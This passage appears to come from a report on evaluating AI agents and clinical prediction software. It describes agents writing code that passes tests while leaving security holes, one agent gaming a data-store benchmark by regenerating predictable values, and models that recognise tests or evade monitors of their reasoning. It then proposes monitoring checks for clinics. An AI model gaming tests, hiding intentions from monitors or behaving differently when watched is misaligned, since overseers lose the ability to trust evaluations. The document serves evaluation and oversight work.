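The researchers manually reviewed code that passed the first two steps but raised a concern in the third or fourth. They confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that let outsiders run commands on the machine. The agent added an input-length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed them all. In 48% of the confirmed failures, the agent had left out a necessary security measure.

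All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate of 170 in 1,030 is weak evidence of how often current agents write vulnerable code. The rate may also be too low for the model tested, since nobody reviewed code that neither security check flagged. Code from a model of any age can pass its tests while failing in a way they don't check. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that made a data store six times as fast by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. It passed every correctness test because nobody had explicitly required the store to keep the data.

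An accurate performance figure can also hide a weakness. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first figure measures how well the model identifies patients over a whole stay, but a nurse deciding how to respond to the current score needs the second.

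### Agents whose own checks miss failures

AI agents now write programs that run without supervision, and they can write checks that call the agents back when something goes wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether such checks work. Agents wrote programs for five tasks and improved them over several rounds. For some types of program, the agents were instructed to state what each rule relied on and write a check for it. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying an observation, and ran the programs without the agents. They counted a program as failed if it lost more than half its original performance.

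The table shows the share of failures in programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that raised no alarm. The simple rule raises an alarm if a program succeeds less than half as often as normal.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% |
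| Compiling a daily report from several apps | 28 | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The agents could usually repair the failures that their checks had missed. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in the report task. In replays of longer use, a timely alarm recovered most of the lost performance, but even a perfect repairer recovered almost none when it waited for the program's own checks.

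The checks failed mostly because they covered too little of what the program recorded. Adding 32 randomly chosen relationships between recorded variables removed most of the misses. Telling Codex that only an alarm would call it back also reduced the share of failures missed in new programs, from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the report task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

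These percentages come from simulated tasks and changes that the researchers designed, and five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, so they don't measure how often programs fail in ordinary use. The results do show that a program can work very well and still have poor checks. This happened because the agents kept a new version only if it did the task better, and nothing in the process rewarded a reliable alarm.

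### Models that recognise a test

Failures can be especially hard to find when software behaves differently under testing. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Two ways to measure it are to show the model records of conversations and ask which came from tests, and to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.2. A model may still recognise a test without leaving any sign, because the first method measures what it can tell when asked and the second measures only what it happens to write down.

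Neither method shows whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To find out, researchers have to vary how real a situation seems and compare the model's behaviour, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it replayed the attack by Mythos 5.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, searching that reasoning may also miss some cases where it recognises a test.

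Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in them, but behaves in the other 10% as it would in real use. A developer runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures. Only about 1,000 of those tests show how the model behaves in real use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. The same correction applies when a reviewer notices only 10% of failures. The situation could be worse if the tests the model recognises are those for the most dangerous behaviour. This seems likely, because tests for scheming tend to involve contrived situations.

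There is also evidence that recognising a test does not have a large effect on behaviour. Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had been told that its target was a real person, so its behaviour in that scenario evidently did not depend much on whether it thought the situation was real. The largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations also did not come mainly from the model behaving differently under test. However, those replays contained few signs of a test, so they can't show what the model would have done if it had recognised one.

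The results for the newer Anthropic models are the hardest to interpret, because these models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected a test more often. The size of the effect probably differs between models and situations, so a low figure for one model's ordinary conversations is weak evidence that the effect is small when another model works as an agent.

### Checks that make failures visible

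The clinics can start by having nurses reread a random sample of messages from the slow queue. Suppose the queue receives 150,000 messages a year, and the unknown failure affects 60 of them. A nurse who rereads ten a day will see one or two of the 60 in a year on average, and has a 77% chance of seeing at least one. This is slow, but a random sample can reveal a failure nobody has thought of, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how common the failure is. It also covers messages that the software marked routine with complete confidence.

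Checking outcomes later can find the same failure with less reading. Suppose 450 patients whose messages went to the slow queue visit an emergency department within a week, and 45 of the 60 are among them. One message in ten would then show the failure, and a nurse who read all 450 would find it on the first day. The check would miss patients who never sought emergency care, so it can't replace the random sample. The clinics also need permission to see other hospitals' records, and they should arrange it before release.

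Both checks work better if the clinics calculate error rates separately for slices, such as messages from relatives, but the choice of slices matters. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the groups' rates of sepsis explained any large differences. But the study had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, since the model can't give them a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and a hospital that looked only at demographic groups would miss this gap.

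Incident reports can reveal a pattern in failures that look isolated to the people who see them. Someone who reads the reports from 30 clinics together can spot a pattern of misplaced messages even if each clinic has only two a year. A report should be quick to write and include the original message and the software's version, so that somebody can replay the case. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when staff become more willing to report and falls when they give up on reporting.

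The clinics should also keep the original 10,000 test messages and run them again after every update and at regular intervals. If the model gets more of them wrong than before, something in the software has changed. Bajaj mentions developers who learned from forum posts in March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun behaving differently about a week earlier, without an announced update. Rerunning saved tests could have revealed the change the same day. If the score on the old messages is unchanged but accuracy on recent ones has fallen, the incoming messages have probably changed, and the test data need new examples. With a language model, a small difference in score means little until someone has repeated the test several times.

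An automatic alarm can help detect problems between these checks, but it should measure results wherever possible. Cao and colleagues also tried a general monitor that learned what normal operation looked like and raised an alarm at any departure from it. In the two arcade games and the server task, it missed at most 18% of failures, but it raised false alarms in 52% to 69% of the changed situations where the program still worked. The simple rule about success raised false alarms in at most 11% of those situations. At the clinics, an alarm that went off whenever patients wrote about something new would go off every flu season, and the staff would soon ignore it.
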